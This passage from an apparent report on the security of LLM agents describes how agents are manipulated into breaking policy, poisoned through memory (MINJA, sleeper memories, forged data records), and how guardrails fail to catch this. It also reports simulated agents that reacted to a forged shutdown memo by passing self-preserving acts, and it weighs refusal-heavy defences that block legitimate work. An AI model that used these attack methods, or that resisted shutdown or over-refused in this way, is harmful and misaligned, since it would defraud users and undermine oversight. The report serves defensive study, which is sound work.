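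The result was different in the shop test, where the researchers added a rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action. GPT-4o broke this rule in 2.5% of attempts, but Qwen2.5 70B broke it in 31.7%. A rule that requires one definite step seems easier to defend than the airline's overlapping conditions, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

GPT-4o's 29.3% and 70.0% are not comparable either, because Nakash and colleagues used only tasks that involved a forbidden request and gave their attacker the complete policy. All these models also date from 2024 or early 2025.

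Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested newer agents in a simulated shop, with attackers who could not see the policy. The attacking model had a cover story and chose among several tactics, such as urgency or a claim that another employee had already agreed, based on the agent's replies. In one scenario, the customer wanted a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address, which needs advance approval. In every scenario, the policy expressly prohibited what the attacker wanted.

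The researchers also tried a version in which the customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation. The table gives the share of attacks in which the agent failed.

| Model | Attack alone | Attack after a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 64% |
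| Mistral-Large-3 | 48% | 64% |

The failure figures overstate how often the attacker got what they wanted. In many scenarios, the customer ran out of tactics and then asked for something the policy did allow, and an agent that refused this too also failed.

The earlier request had this effect even though it gave the customer no additional rights. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the effect to trust and rapport. To check whether the agents were failing only because the policy was far back in a longer conversation, they sent the full text again just before the attack. The two models they tested failed 51.3% of the time with the reminder and 50.4% without it. A real supplier relationship includes years of legitimate requests, but an agent would see only those in its context.

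### More rules, more judgement or more refusals

Cao favours clearer rules. One sentence stating whether a passenger may change a flight after an upgrade would settle the matter for every customer and every model. Staff and customers can also read and challenge a written rule, which is hard to do with a model's intuition. When the benchmark's maintainers revised it, they edited individual tasks instead of the policy, so one task now allows an upgrade followed by a change and another does not.

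However, nobody can write a rule for a case they have not thought of, and every new clause may interact badly with the existing ones. The airline's policy had 24 conditional clauses and 15 loopholes, while the shop's had 13 clauses and two loopholes. The CRAFT results suggest that a detailed policy also helps an attacker who can read it. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found that the agents they tested often failed to enforce even explicit rules.

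The alternative is to let the model consider what a rule is for. A good bookkeeper who received two invoices for one delivery on the same day would add them up, whether or not the firm had a cumulative limit. Only this kind of judgement can deal with a case that no one anticipated. But a model that uses judgement may be inconsistent, as GPT-5 was in its two readings of the cancellation policy, and a persistent manipulator can try to argue it into making an exception. Nakash and colleagues found that agents which had rejected a false premise often accepted it when the customer brought it up again later.

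An agent can also refuse or pass the case to a person whenever no rule covers it. This is well justified for payments, because a firm can pay a delayed invoice later but may never recover a fraudulent transfer. Accordingly, *FraudBench* (2026), a test for banking agents, can count refusing, escalating or leaving a fraud control in place as a success.

Caution can also keep agents from completing ordinary tasks, though. Boisvert and colleagues had GPT-4o act as a judge that stopped any task in which it detected an attack. This lowered the success rate of attacks on the GPT-4o agent from 29.3% to 22.7%, but it also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 47.3% to 33.3%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, the judge barely reduced the completion of ordinary tasks. Escalation also relies on a reviewer with time to think, and Microsoft's red team wore reviewers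 down with repeated requests.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues devised a score that gives an agent credit for safely refusing an attack only in proportion to its success on related legitimate requests. If an attack has two legitimate counterparts, an agent that refuses the attack but completes only one of the counterparts earns half a point, and an agent that refuses everything earns nothing.

They used the score to compare two defences. Tool-Guard applies fixed checks written from the policy, and Policy-Guard has a second model read the conversation and block improper actions. Both reduced the average failure rate from about 39% to about 30%. But Tool-Guard raised the score by an average of 8.6 percentage points, while Policy-Guard raised it by only 2.0 and slightly lowered it for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Tool-Guard was better at stopping attacks without obstructing legitimate customers,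 although its fixed checks can miss a violation that is evident only from the conversation.

The bookkeeping firm can combine remedies. It can write down the cumulative limit, define a new account as one the firm has never paid into, and have software enforce both. It can then let the agent use its judgement to hold a suspicious payment for the finance manager, but never to waive a rule. A manipulator who persuaded the agent could still get only what the written rules already allowed. Some honest suppliers would be paid later, and the firm would have to track how many held invoices turned out to be genuine.

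## False facts stored in an agent's memory

Memory poisoning means planting false records in an agent's memory for it to rely on in later tasks. If an attacker plants a false note in the bookkeeping agent's memory, the agent can search its notes, log the search accurately and still retrieve false information. This differs from forging a record of a search, which can make the agent skip the real search but leaves its notes accurate.

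### How "a web page says X" becomes "X"

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide the use of memory into writing, retrieval and use. During a task, either the model decides to save something or a separate program, the memory manager, reads the conversation and chooses what to keep. When a later request arrives, the software typically retrieves the records whose meaning is closest to it and adds them to the agent context:

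memory after the task = memory before it + new records

later decision = LLM(new request, records retrieved for it)

The second line doesn't include the original web page or email. The model can't find out where the record came from unless the record lists its source.

Information about how a web page displays its text can be lost before an agent saves anything to memory. In August 2026 the security vendor Forcepoint demonstrated an attack on a travel assistant, using a web page with hidden text that recommended a fake provider. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, a program extracted both the visible and hidden text and gave it to the model as plain text, so the model could not tell that the recommendation was hidden from human visitors. The assistant stored the recommendation as a trusted fact and repeated it when the user later asked for travel advice. This proof of concept does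 not show how often such an attack would work.

Summarizing an agent's notes can also remove the record of where a claim came from. Suppose the bookkeeping agent notes that "a web page says this supplier has changed banks", and a weekly summary shortens this to "this supplier has changed banks". A month later, the agent can't distinguish that line from something the owner told it. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a document that falsely claims the user prefers to disclose data publicly. The agent condenses the claim into the user's profile and later tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

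Summarizing can also weaken an attack. In tests of ten agents, *MemPoison* (2026) found that memories storing text in intact chunks were the most vulnerable. Summarized notes lost part of the attacker's message, and memories that split text into separate facts were even less vulnerable. False records from tools or other agents did more damage than those from a user's messages.

An agent could save less, but it would lose some of the benefit of memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that writing and retrieving records liberally helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

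### MINJA and its critics

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the answers. The agent stores past requests, along with its own reasoning, in a memory shared by all its users. When it receives a new request, it uses the most similar stored records as examples.

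In a medical version, the attacker wants questions about one patient to return another patient's data. The attacker asks routine questions about the first patient and adds a claim that the data has moved to the second patient's record. The agent reasons from this claim and stores the exchange. The attacker then shortens the claim step by step, while the agent copies the reasoning from its earlier records. Eventually the memory contains an innocent question followed by the agent's own wrong reasoning, with no trace of the attacker's claim.

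Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents that handled medical records, shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, the attacker got the agent to include the false reasoning in output meant for storage in 98.2% of attempts, and 76.8% of later questions about the chosen subject produced the attacker's result. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for products in one of the shopping tests.

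In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argued that these conditions were idealized because a working system would already contain genuine records. They repeated the attack on a medical-record agent, first with an empty memory and then with six records, two of them about the targeted patient.

| Genuine records in memory | Records retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
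|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 6–7% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The agent retrieves only a few records into its context, so genuine records can keep false ones out. This explains why the attack became more effective again when the agent retrieved more records. Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital system containing millions of records would be very hard to poison.

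That conclusion goes well beyond their test, which used a single pair of patients and only two to four malicious requests. The original study used 15, and the attacker shortened each one several times. The agent in their test also measured similarity by counting the characters that differ between two texts, which put the attacker's requests at a disadvantage because they still contained the second patient's number.

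When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests in memory from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for patient numbers but stayed above 80% for medications and products. The total number of records probably matters less than how many correct ones closely resemble the question. For example, a bookkeeping agent with years of notes may have none about a supplier the firm took on last week.

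Giving each user a separate memory would block the basic attack. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over another user's account, but doing so is much harder than signing up as a customer.

### Sleeper memories

An attacker can poison an agent's memory through a document, without talking to the agent. In what Pulipaka and colleagues call sleeper memory poisoning, a user asks an assistant to read a web page, email or file that the attacker controls. Text in the document makes the assistant save a false statement about the user, such as that they prefer a certain brand or always want files uploaded to a certain address. The statement has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

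The first step is instruction injection, because the text contains an instruction for the assistant to save something. By the time the harm occurs, that instruction is no longer in the context, so a guardrail that inspects the later conversation will find only what appears to be a user preference.

The researchers had one model propose reusable wording for the attack and another critique the attempts that failed. They also reworded the false memories to resemble questions the user would probably ask later, much as a dishonest publisher writes a tool description to match likely requests. They then tested 700 combinations of documents and false memories. The table covers only the 200 meant to change what an agent does.

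| Model | Stored when the model manages its own memory | Stored by a separate memory manager | Acted on in a related task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored the false memories, but it usually acted on the ones it was given. None of the six models was good at ignoring a relevant false memory once it was stored, so it matters a great deal whether a model stores it in the first place. The software around the model also had an effect, as GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style used for Claude or Gemini.

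The 60–89% range in the paper's abstract comes from the last column and excludes every attack that failed at an earlier stage. Across all three stages, the attack changed the agent's actions in 3–66% of related tasks and at most 5% of unrelated ones. These combined results are a better measure of risk than multiplying the separate rates, which would give a higher figure for some models, such as about 79% for GPT-5.4.

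Pulipaka and colleagues also took attacks that had already succeeded and tried them by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. The selection of attacks helps explain why Claude's result is so far above the 6.5% in the table. The test confirms that the attack works on real products but does not measure how often.

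Warnings in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. For false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, an automatically refined warning cut the storage rate on Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to that warning. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same warning kept the rate at zero even against the adapted attack. Marking outside text as untrusted and adding a reminder reduced the storage rate on GPT-5.5 from 99.8% to 4.6%, but on DeepSeek V4 Pro only from 96.2% to 78.8%.

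### Eighty agents in eight simulated worlds

Agents that work together can also pass a false fact to one another. The company Emergence AI tested this in eight simulated cities of ten agents each. *Emergence World* (2026) describes the platform, which keeps agents running for long periods so researchers can see whether the effects of an attack spread and how the population recovers.

According to Inc. Russia, seven of the eight cities each used a single model, and the eighth used a mixture. Most ran for 16 days. The mixed city ran for 21, and the Grok 4.3 city failed on the fourth day when its agents ran out of energy.

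Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers sent the agents malicious messages, some with a link to a harmful page and others with the instructions in the message itself. In all seven cities attacked, agents recognized the danger and warned their neighbours. Some kept handling the material anyway, and in a few cases they saved it to long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* points out that someone checking right after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

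On the tenth day, all the agents saw a forged memo from their city's administrator with the false claim that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. In every affected city, some agents acted or published before they checked the claim, and they could then pass it on as true. Within 78 minutes, the city on Gemini 3.5 Flash adopted an act to preserve its legacy, and over the next five days it passed further constitutional amendments, including one that abolished its central bank. In the DeepSeek city, several agents investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude city took two days to publish a correction.

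Each model had only one city to itself, so these times are weak evidence of which model is more careful. The agents were also reacting to a message that appeared to come from the person in charge, which many employees would believe too. The correction in the DeepSeek city is more informative, because by the time somebody disproves a claim, agents may have based other records and decisions on it, and removing the original claim leaves those in place.

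### Several records from one source

A false claim can look well supported when an agent's memory holds several copies of it. Suppose a bookkeeping agent reads an email containing the false claim that a supplier has changed banks. The agent saves the claim, then repeats it in a weekly summary and again in a note about the next payment. A later search returns three records that agree, but all three are based on the same email.

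He and Yu call it false corroboration when copies of one source are treated as independent confirmation. Three independent sources that are each wrong 10% of the time would all be wrong once in a thousand cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but three copies of one such source are all wrong whenever the original is, which is 10% of the time.

To avoid counting copies as evidence, the memory has to record what each entry came from. He and Yu trace every entry back to its roots, the original messages or documents it depends on. Two entries, u and v, count as independent only if

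roots(u) ≠ ∅, roots(v) ≠ ∅ and roots(u) ∩ roots(v) = ∅

Memory entries count as separate evidence only if each has at least one original source that the system's policy accepts and they have no original sources in common. The three entries about the supplier all lead back to one email, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The rule works only on connections that the system has recorded. A fraudster who emails from two addresses creates two roots. Similarly, different-looking pages by one author misled the search agents that Chen and colleagues tested. To discover that two sources share an author, the agent would have to check evidence outside its memory.

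Attackers can also spread a falsehood over several records. *MemPoison* includes attacks that often succeed only if the agent retrieves several false records together, each plausible by itself. The earlier defence A-MemGuard looks for records that depart from a consensus. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that it can't be used on a memory of simple facts, because these contain no reasoning to compare. A consensus check that counted copies separately would also favour whoever had planted the most copies.

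### Keeping the source and type of each record

In He and Yu's design, every record has a type and a list of the records it depends on. Some types cover reports from an authenticated sender and events that the system observed, some cover conclusions drawn from earlier records, and others cover unverified material, such as retrieved text and the model's own guesses.

The system never reclassifies a record that depends on unverified material as an observed event or an authenticated report, however often the agent summarizes it. Even an authenticated email from the supplier shows only that the supplier reported a new account. New records don't overwrite old ones, so the owner can trace a claim to its source and find everything derived from it.

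In He and Yu's design, a separate program checks each statement the agent is about to make about itself, its user or a named contact. It checks whether the records support the statement, whether it is still current and whether this recipient may see it. In a test on 24 cases that He and Yu wrote themselves, the program let through none of the 19 unsafe statements without qualification and kept all five supported ones. A simpler rule based on source tags let through 18 of the 19.

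The program received these cases in structured form, and no language model took part. The result shows that the program followed its rules, but a real system would also have to extract claims from ordinary prose and assign them the right types. The design controls what the agent says, so the bookkeeping firm would need a similar check in front of its payment tool.

Memory shared between agents needs the same kind of record for every transfer. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) stores each item's history of sharing and reuse, along with a trust score and a hazard score, where the attacker cannot modify them.

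Defences that judge only the text have done badly. Sunil and colleagues gave each new record a trust score between 0 and 1, based partly on a model's assessment. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 records it considered, leaving the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave 82 records a perfect score and accepted them, but 54 were poisoned. Lowering the scores of older records would not have helped much, because the false and genuine records started with the same score.

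Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen requests for MINJA attacks. Given a warning tailored to the medical agent, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 malicious requests in one medical test but none of the 135 in the shopping test. With a general warning, it caught 53 of the 135 malicious shopping requests but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests in the same medical test.

### Holding contradictions for confirmation

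Comparing a new record with established facts avoids the need to judge the record's wording. Sunil and colleagues suggest using a database that nobody can alter through the agent to check a claim that a patient's data has moved. Forcepoint advises companies to reject risky memories, quarantine them, mark them as untrusted or ask the user to confirm them.

The bookkeeping firm's software could compare each note about a bank account with the supplier list. If the two differed, it would keep both, mark the conflict and hold the payment until an employee had phoned the supplier. It should not default to the newer entry, because a fraudster's claim will usually be the newer one.

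This check catches only falsehoods that contradict other information. It misses a false account number for a new supplier, or an invented preference attributed to the owner. It will also flag honest suppliers who change banks.

Some false records will therefore get through. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) assumes this and measures how useful a memory remains while it contains poisoned records, rather than how many of them a defence detects. How useful the bookkeeping agent's notes remain depends largely on which decisions they can determine. If the payment tool takes account numbers only from the supplier list, and the agent can't edit that list, a false account number in the notes can delay a payment but can't redirect it.

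## Why guardrails miss manipulation

A guardrail is a filter or checking model that inspects what an agent reads or is about to do, and may block it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that defences concentrate on injection attacks, while manipulation and poisoning get less attention. A developer who installs a guardrail to stop fraud may therefore be using a tool designed for a different problem.

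### What each defence looks for

An input filter is a classifier that reads text before the agent does. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small one, with at most 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so it can run on an ordinary processor. *RAISED* (2026) describes one setup, in which the classifier scores each new tool result for safety and the software replaces the whole result with an omission notice if the score is below 0.5.

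Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, explain that Prompt Guard 2 looks only for explicit jailbreak techniques, such as phrases that tell a model to ignore its previous instructions and text that mimics a model's internal formatting. Meta narrowed the filter because its predecessor, which also looked for subtler attempts to change an agent's goal, raised too many false alarms, as it had no information about what the user wanted.

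Other filters are more sophisticated but still look for instructions. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes IntentGuard, which has the agent's own model list the instructions it intends to follow, then flags any that came from untrusted data. In one web test, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8.5%. But an invoice that merely states a false account number contains no instruction for the model to list.

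An action check compares what the agent does with what the user asked for. AlignmentCheck, part of the same Meta toolkit as Prompt Guard 2, uses a large language model to check the agent's reasoning and actions for a change of goal. If an AI travel agent starts summarizing its user's private conversations for an unknown website, AlignmentCheck should stop it.

Two other defences change the agent itself. Developers can train its model to disregard instructions that arrive in data, as most large vendors now do to some extent. They can also use a plan-then-execute design, in which the agent plans its actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. A malicious invoice then can't add a step that forwards the supplier list to a stranger, but it can still supply the account number for a payment already in the plan.

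### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on input filters and action checks runs as follows:

1. Input filters look for orders, or for the stock phrases of a jailbreak.
2. Manipulation may contain neither, because a false account number or a forged sender is only a statement.
3. Action checks ask whether the agent's action fits the user's task.
4. Manipulation leaves the task intact. The owner asked the agent to pay the week's invoices, and it pays an invoice.
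5. Both guardrails can therefore work exactly as designed and still let the attack through.

Guardrails can fail in this way, but they won't necessarily. A filter might happen to react to something else in the text, or an action check might catch an inconsistency in the invoice.

The weakest premise is probably that the task stays intact, because whether it does depends on how precisely one describes the task. Paying a supplier fits the owner's request, but paying a criminal's account doesn't, even if the agent believes the account is the supplier's. An action check could in principle work at this level of detail, but it would need its own evidence of who owns the account. AlignmentCheck has only the agent's record of its work, in which the agent has already accepted the false account number.

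*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "action injection" from "action deflection". Action injection adds something to the task, such as emailing a password to a stranger. Action deflection alters a step the agent was going to take anyway, such as by changing the recipient of a payment. An action check has a reasonable chance of detecting the extra email, but it may miss the redirected payment, which looks much like the one the owner wanted.

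Their tests also show how a guardrail can score well without protecting against fraud. They count text as an attack only if it goes beyond what its author has a right to decide. A résumé that falsely claims approval from the personnel department counts, even though it contains no instruction. A supplier's own invoice with an inflated amount doesn't count, because suppliers may set their prices. This boundary is sensible for a study of injection, but a defence could pass every such test and still let the bookkeeping agent pay inflated invoices.

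Action checks can also miss an instruction that looks like part of the task. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a user who wanted to replicate a project and asked an agent to download the data by following a document. The document told the agent to open ten terminal windows, which the download didn't require. The guardrail DeAction approved this because it treated the instruction as normal guidance. The fraudster's invoice contains even fewer signs of manipulation for such a check to detect.

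Training against injected orders has a similar limit. A model can learn to ignore an instruction in an invoice to forward the supplier list, but it still has to read the invoice's amount and account number. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training can never make an agent's actions safe, because safety depends on what authority the user has granted and the model's inputs don't contain this information. This claim is too strong for the bookkeeping agent, because its prompt does contain its payment limit. But it does apply to the account number, since training can't teach the model who opened an account last week.

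### How the guardrails did against forged records

Choi and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5.2 with their 108 agent data injection attacks, which plant text that the model mistakes for data from a trusted tool. The table gives the results for three of the defences they tried, with counts calculated from the percentages.

| Defence added to GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks out of 108 | Attack success rate |
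|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (input filter) | 54 | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck (action check) | 49 | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT (plan-then-execute) | 44 | 40.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 attacks. It did flag 326 of the benchmark's 935 instruction injections (34.9%), so the filter was running and could detect some injected instructions. The attacks imitate the structure of an email or a comment, which evidently doesn't resemble the fake system text that Prompt Guard 2 is meant to catch.

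AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the attacks and asked for human review of the other 14. Choi and colleagues found that only one of these 14 warnings identified the planted data as the cause. The other 13 gave unrelated reasons. The number of successful attacks fell by just four, so most of the warnings probably concerned attacks that would have failed anyway.

IsolateGPT did a little better. The researchers suspect this is because the part of the agent that runs the tools has no other task and so pays closer attention to the structure of the results. Chance could also explain part of the nine-attack difference. Four in ten forgeries still worked because they didn't need to change the plan.

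The people who designed the attacks also wrote the test, and they deliberately left out the patterns these guardrails look for, so independent evidence is useful. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) provides some, using 4,200 pairs of business emails written to differ in a single clause. In one pair, the first email claimed that company rules had already authorized the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the second said only that an automated reply would be fine.

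AUROC measures how well a filter distinguishes emails that claim authority from neutral ones. It is the probability that the filter rates a randomly chosen email with a claim of authority as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The original Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

Those scores confirm that the result on forged records was not specific to one benchmark. They don't make Prompt Guard 2 a bad product, because neither kind of email contains jailbreak wording, and whether the claim of authority is false depends on what the user has agreed to, which isn't part of the filter's input.

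Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained further to resist injected instructions. In the test, the user asked only for a summary of some emails, so the agent should not have replied to any of them. The ordinary Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have suppressed reactions to familiar attack patterns without teaching the model what its user had permitted.

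However, the false claims of authority caused few of the failures. SecAlign also replied to 85.1% of the neutral emails, and the ordinary model replied to 49.8%. Both models mostly failed by doing more than the user had asked, whether or not the email contained a false claim. The result is a reason to be wary of this kind of training, but it is weaker evidence about deception than the 88.2% figure suggests.

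### Approval prompts that repeat the forgery

Many agents ask a person for approval before doing something risky. The person knows what they wanted, so this helps when the agent has misunderstood the task. It helps much less when the agent has accepted a false fact, because the agent usually writes the explanation the person reads.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent asks the finance manager to approve €8,400 for a supplier and adds that a colleague confirmed the new account by phone on Thursday. A careful manager would ask whether anyone had checked the account, and the agent has already said that someone did. If the record of the call is forged, the manager gets false assurance from the firm's own agent. The agent's summary also replaces the strange text in the mailbox with a normal sentence, so the manager doesn't see wording that might have raised suspicion.

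A shorter approval prompt doesn't solve the problem. When a forged tool record persuaded Claude Code to merge malicious code it had never examined, the approval prompt showed only the command and the number of the proposed change, with nothing about the code or why the agent thought it was safe. The developer could approve the merge on trust or repeat the whole review.

Warnings can mislead a reviewer too. A manager who received one of AlignmentCheck's 13 misdirected warnings might check the stated reason, find nothing wrong and approve the payment. Approval adds protection only if the manager sees at least one relevant fact that hasn't passed through the model, such as an account number that the software copies straight from the supplier list.

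### Training filters to recognise forgeries

Choi and colleagues suggest training filters on forged records as well as on orders. This seems promising because honest suppliers rarely imitate the agent's data format in their emails. Filters may therefore miss forged records partly because of a gap in their training data.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that examine a model's internal activity instead of its input text. The probes were trained on 400 clean conversations and 400 containing injected tool results, including some with forged structural markers. Like MindGuard, they need access to the model's internals.

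False alarms are the main obstacle to catching manipulation. A forwarded email legitimately contains a second sender, and programmers often paste records and logs into their comments. A filter that flagged all such text would interrupt a lot of ordinary work, but one that allows it can also miss forgeries that look the same.

Good results on a standard test don't show that a filter will work on real tool output. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested existing detectors on the kind of text that tools actually return. On BIPIA, a widely used test collection, a detector named PIGuard caught nearly every injection with a false-alarm rate of 1%. On real tool output, it missed almost every injection at the same false-alarm rate. PIGuard also gave its highest possible danger score to a harmless message confirming a password change. A filter for forged records would need testing on output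 from the tools it protects, including plenty of genuine data.

Stricter filtering can make an agent useless. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents on tasks where they had to follow helpful instructions in their surroundings and ignore irrelevant ones. With GPT-5.4 mini, a filter called SIC reduced the rate at which the agent followed irrelevant instructions from 0.65 to 0.03. But it also reduced the agent's task completion score from 0.36 to 0.01, because it removed the helpful instructions too.

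Even an excellent detector of forged records would miss lies in plain prose. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every such lie without also blocking some true claims, such as a department head's genuine approval of a travel refund. The argument assumes that the agent can't check the claim. An agent that can ask the department head may avoid this tradeoff, but then it is protected by the department head's answer rather than by the policy.

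### Attacks that mix orders with lies

Defenders of guardrails can point out that attackers rarely rely on false claims alone. Both web campaigns that Zscaler found combined false claims with instructions to the agent, and a filter that catches the instructions may stop the whole attack.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar attack from 2025. Security researchers wrote an email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. It claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorization to retrieve employee profiles, then told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. The attack worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests when the user made one particular request.

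The instruction in that email was explicit enough that a filter could have detected it. Yet OpenAI reports that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch such fully developed attacks. When an instruction appears among plausible business details, the filter has to determine whether those details are real, and it often lacks the context to do so.

The model's own training seems to help more. OpenAI says that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of try to extract private information, and that most of these fail because the model refuses. OpenAI is describing its own product, and it is presumably less likely to notice attacks that succeed. But its account is consistent with the results for GPT-5.2, which resisted almost all of the benchmark's injected orders without any added guardrail.

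How much this helps depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants private data usually has to get the agent to do something outside its task, and a guardrail can look for that. Such actions are difficult to spot if the user's request is vague. In another example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to deal with the overnight emails, and misinformation in one of them leads it to share the user's bank statements. Answering emails can involve sending attachments, so the action isn't obviously outside the task.

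An attacker who wants to redirect a payment doesn't need the agent to take an extra action, and so doesn't need to give it an instruction. Attackers may also include instructions today only out of habit, and could stop. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that an attacker can keep the same aim and change whatever evidence a defence inspects.

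### What cheap filters still catch

The best case for guardrails is that crude attacks are common and can be stopped with little loss of useful work. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested Meta's guardrails on recordings of ten models working through AgentDojo's tasks, with one type of injected instruction. Prompt Guard 2 reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. AlignmentCheck reduced the attack success rate to 2.9%, but task completion fell to 43.1%. Chennabasappa and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1.75% and a completion rate of 42.7% when both guardrails are used.

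These figures come from the developers, who acknowledge that the benchmark covers a narrow class of attacks. Prompt Guard 2 still looks worth using for models that often follow injected instructions. It adds much less protection to a model like GPT-5.2, which already resists nearly all such instructions on its own.

A smaller test, reported in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), shows the same narrow competence. Prompt Guard 2 flagged all three explicit jailbreaks used as a control, but none of five other examples of attack text. Protect AI's competing filter flagged the same three jailbreaks and three of the five examples. Neither filter flagged any of 19 further sets of test material. The numbers are too small to rank the two products, but they suggest that a filter's success with obvious jailbreaks is a poor guide to whether it can detect anything else.

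More elaborate defences face the same trade-off. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested several on simulated personal assistants, customer-service agents and agents that work in a computer terminal, using models from five developers. They found no defence that consistently combined strong security with strong performance on ordinary tasks, even though their tests concentrate on attacks that exceed their author's authority and leave out ordinary lies about prices.

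The bookkeeping firm would lose little by running a cheap filter on its mailbox. The filter would stop some opportunists, especially if the agent uses a small or old model. The firm should send flagged emails to an employee instead of deleting them, because a false alarm could otherwise leave a supplier unpaid. It also shouldn't treat an email as verified just because the filter didn't flag it.

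## Source verification

Source verification means checking a claim against independent evidence and checking the reliability of whoever makes it. For example, the wording of an email can't show who owns a bank account, so an agent that needs to know has to look outside the email.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm receives an email giving new bank details for a furniture supplier. The firm needs to check whether the account really belongs to the supplier, whether the supplier is a reliable source, and whether the supplier sent the email at all. These are separate questions, because an honest supplier may mistype its own account number and a company with a poor record may still give the right one. Signatures and other trusted metadata can help establish who sent the email, but the firm needs other evidence to judge whether the account number is correct and the supplier is reliable.

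Schlichtkrull proposes that agents use methods from automated fact-checking, in which software does some of the work of professional fact-checkers. His pipeline has five steps: choosing which claims to check, retrieving evidence, judging the sources, deciding what to believe, and explaining the decision.

### Choosing which claims to check

A supplier writes that it delivered 20 chairs for €950 and has moved to a new account because its bank merged with another. It also gives a phone number for questions. Checking all of this would be slow, so Schlichtkrull suggests that agents prioritise as human fact-checkers do, starting with the claims that would do the most harm if false. Quicker checks may be enough for the rest.

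In this case, checking the account number takes priority over checking the merger, because an error in it could cost the firm the whole payment. News reports might confirm the merger, but a fraudster could cite a real one, so the reports would not show who owns the account.

Some of the techniques that Schlichtkrull reviews rely on a model's confidence, for example by discarding documents that the model is highly confident are false. Using confidence to skip checks on claims that seem true would be risky, since manipulators try to make their claims seem true. It is safer to choose which claims to check by their type, so that any change of bank details triggers a check, however plausible it looks.

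### Finding evidence the sender does not control

The firm should call the supplier on a number from its supplier list or from an invoice older than the notice, because a fraudster would answer the number in the email. A web search is unlikely to help, since the supplier's account number may not appear online, and a page that does show it could be the fraudster's.

For public claims, such as the health benefits of a product, Schlichtkrull recommends searching databases of earlier fact-checks, such as Google's FactCheck Explorer. Misleading claims often recur, so somebody may already have debunked the claim being checked. Researchers regard this as cheating in their own tests, because a new claim may not have been fact-checked yet, but an agent has no reason to ignore an existing fact-check.

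### Judging the source

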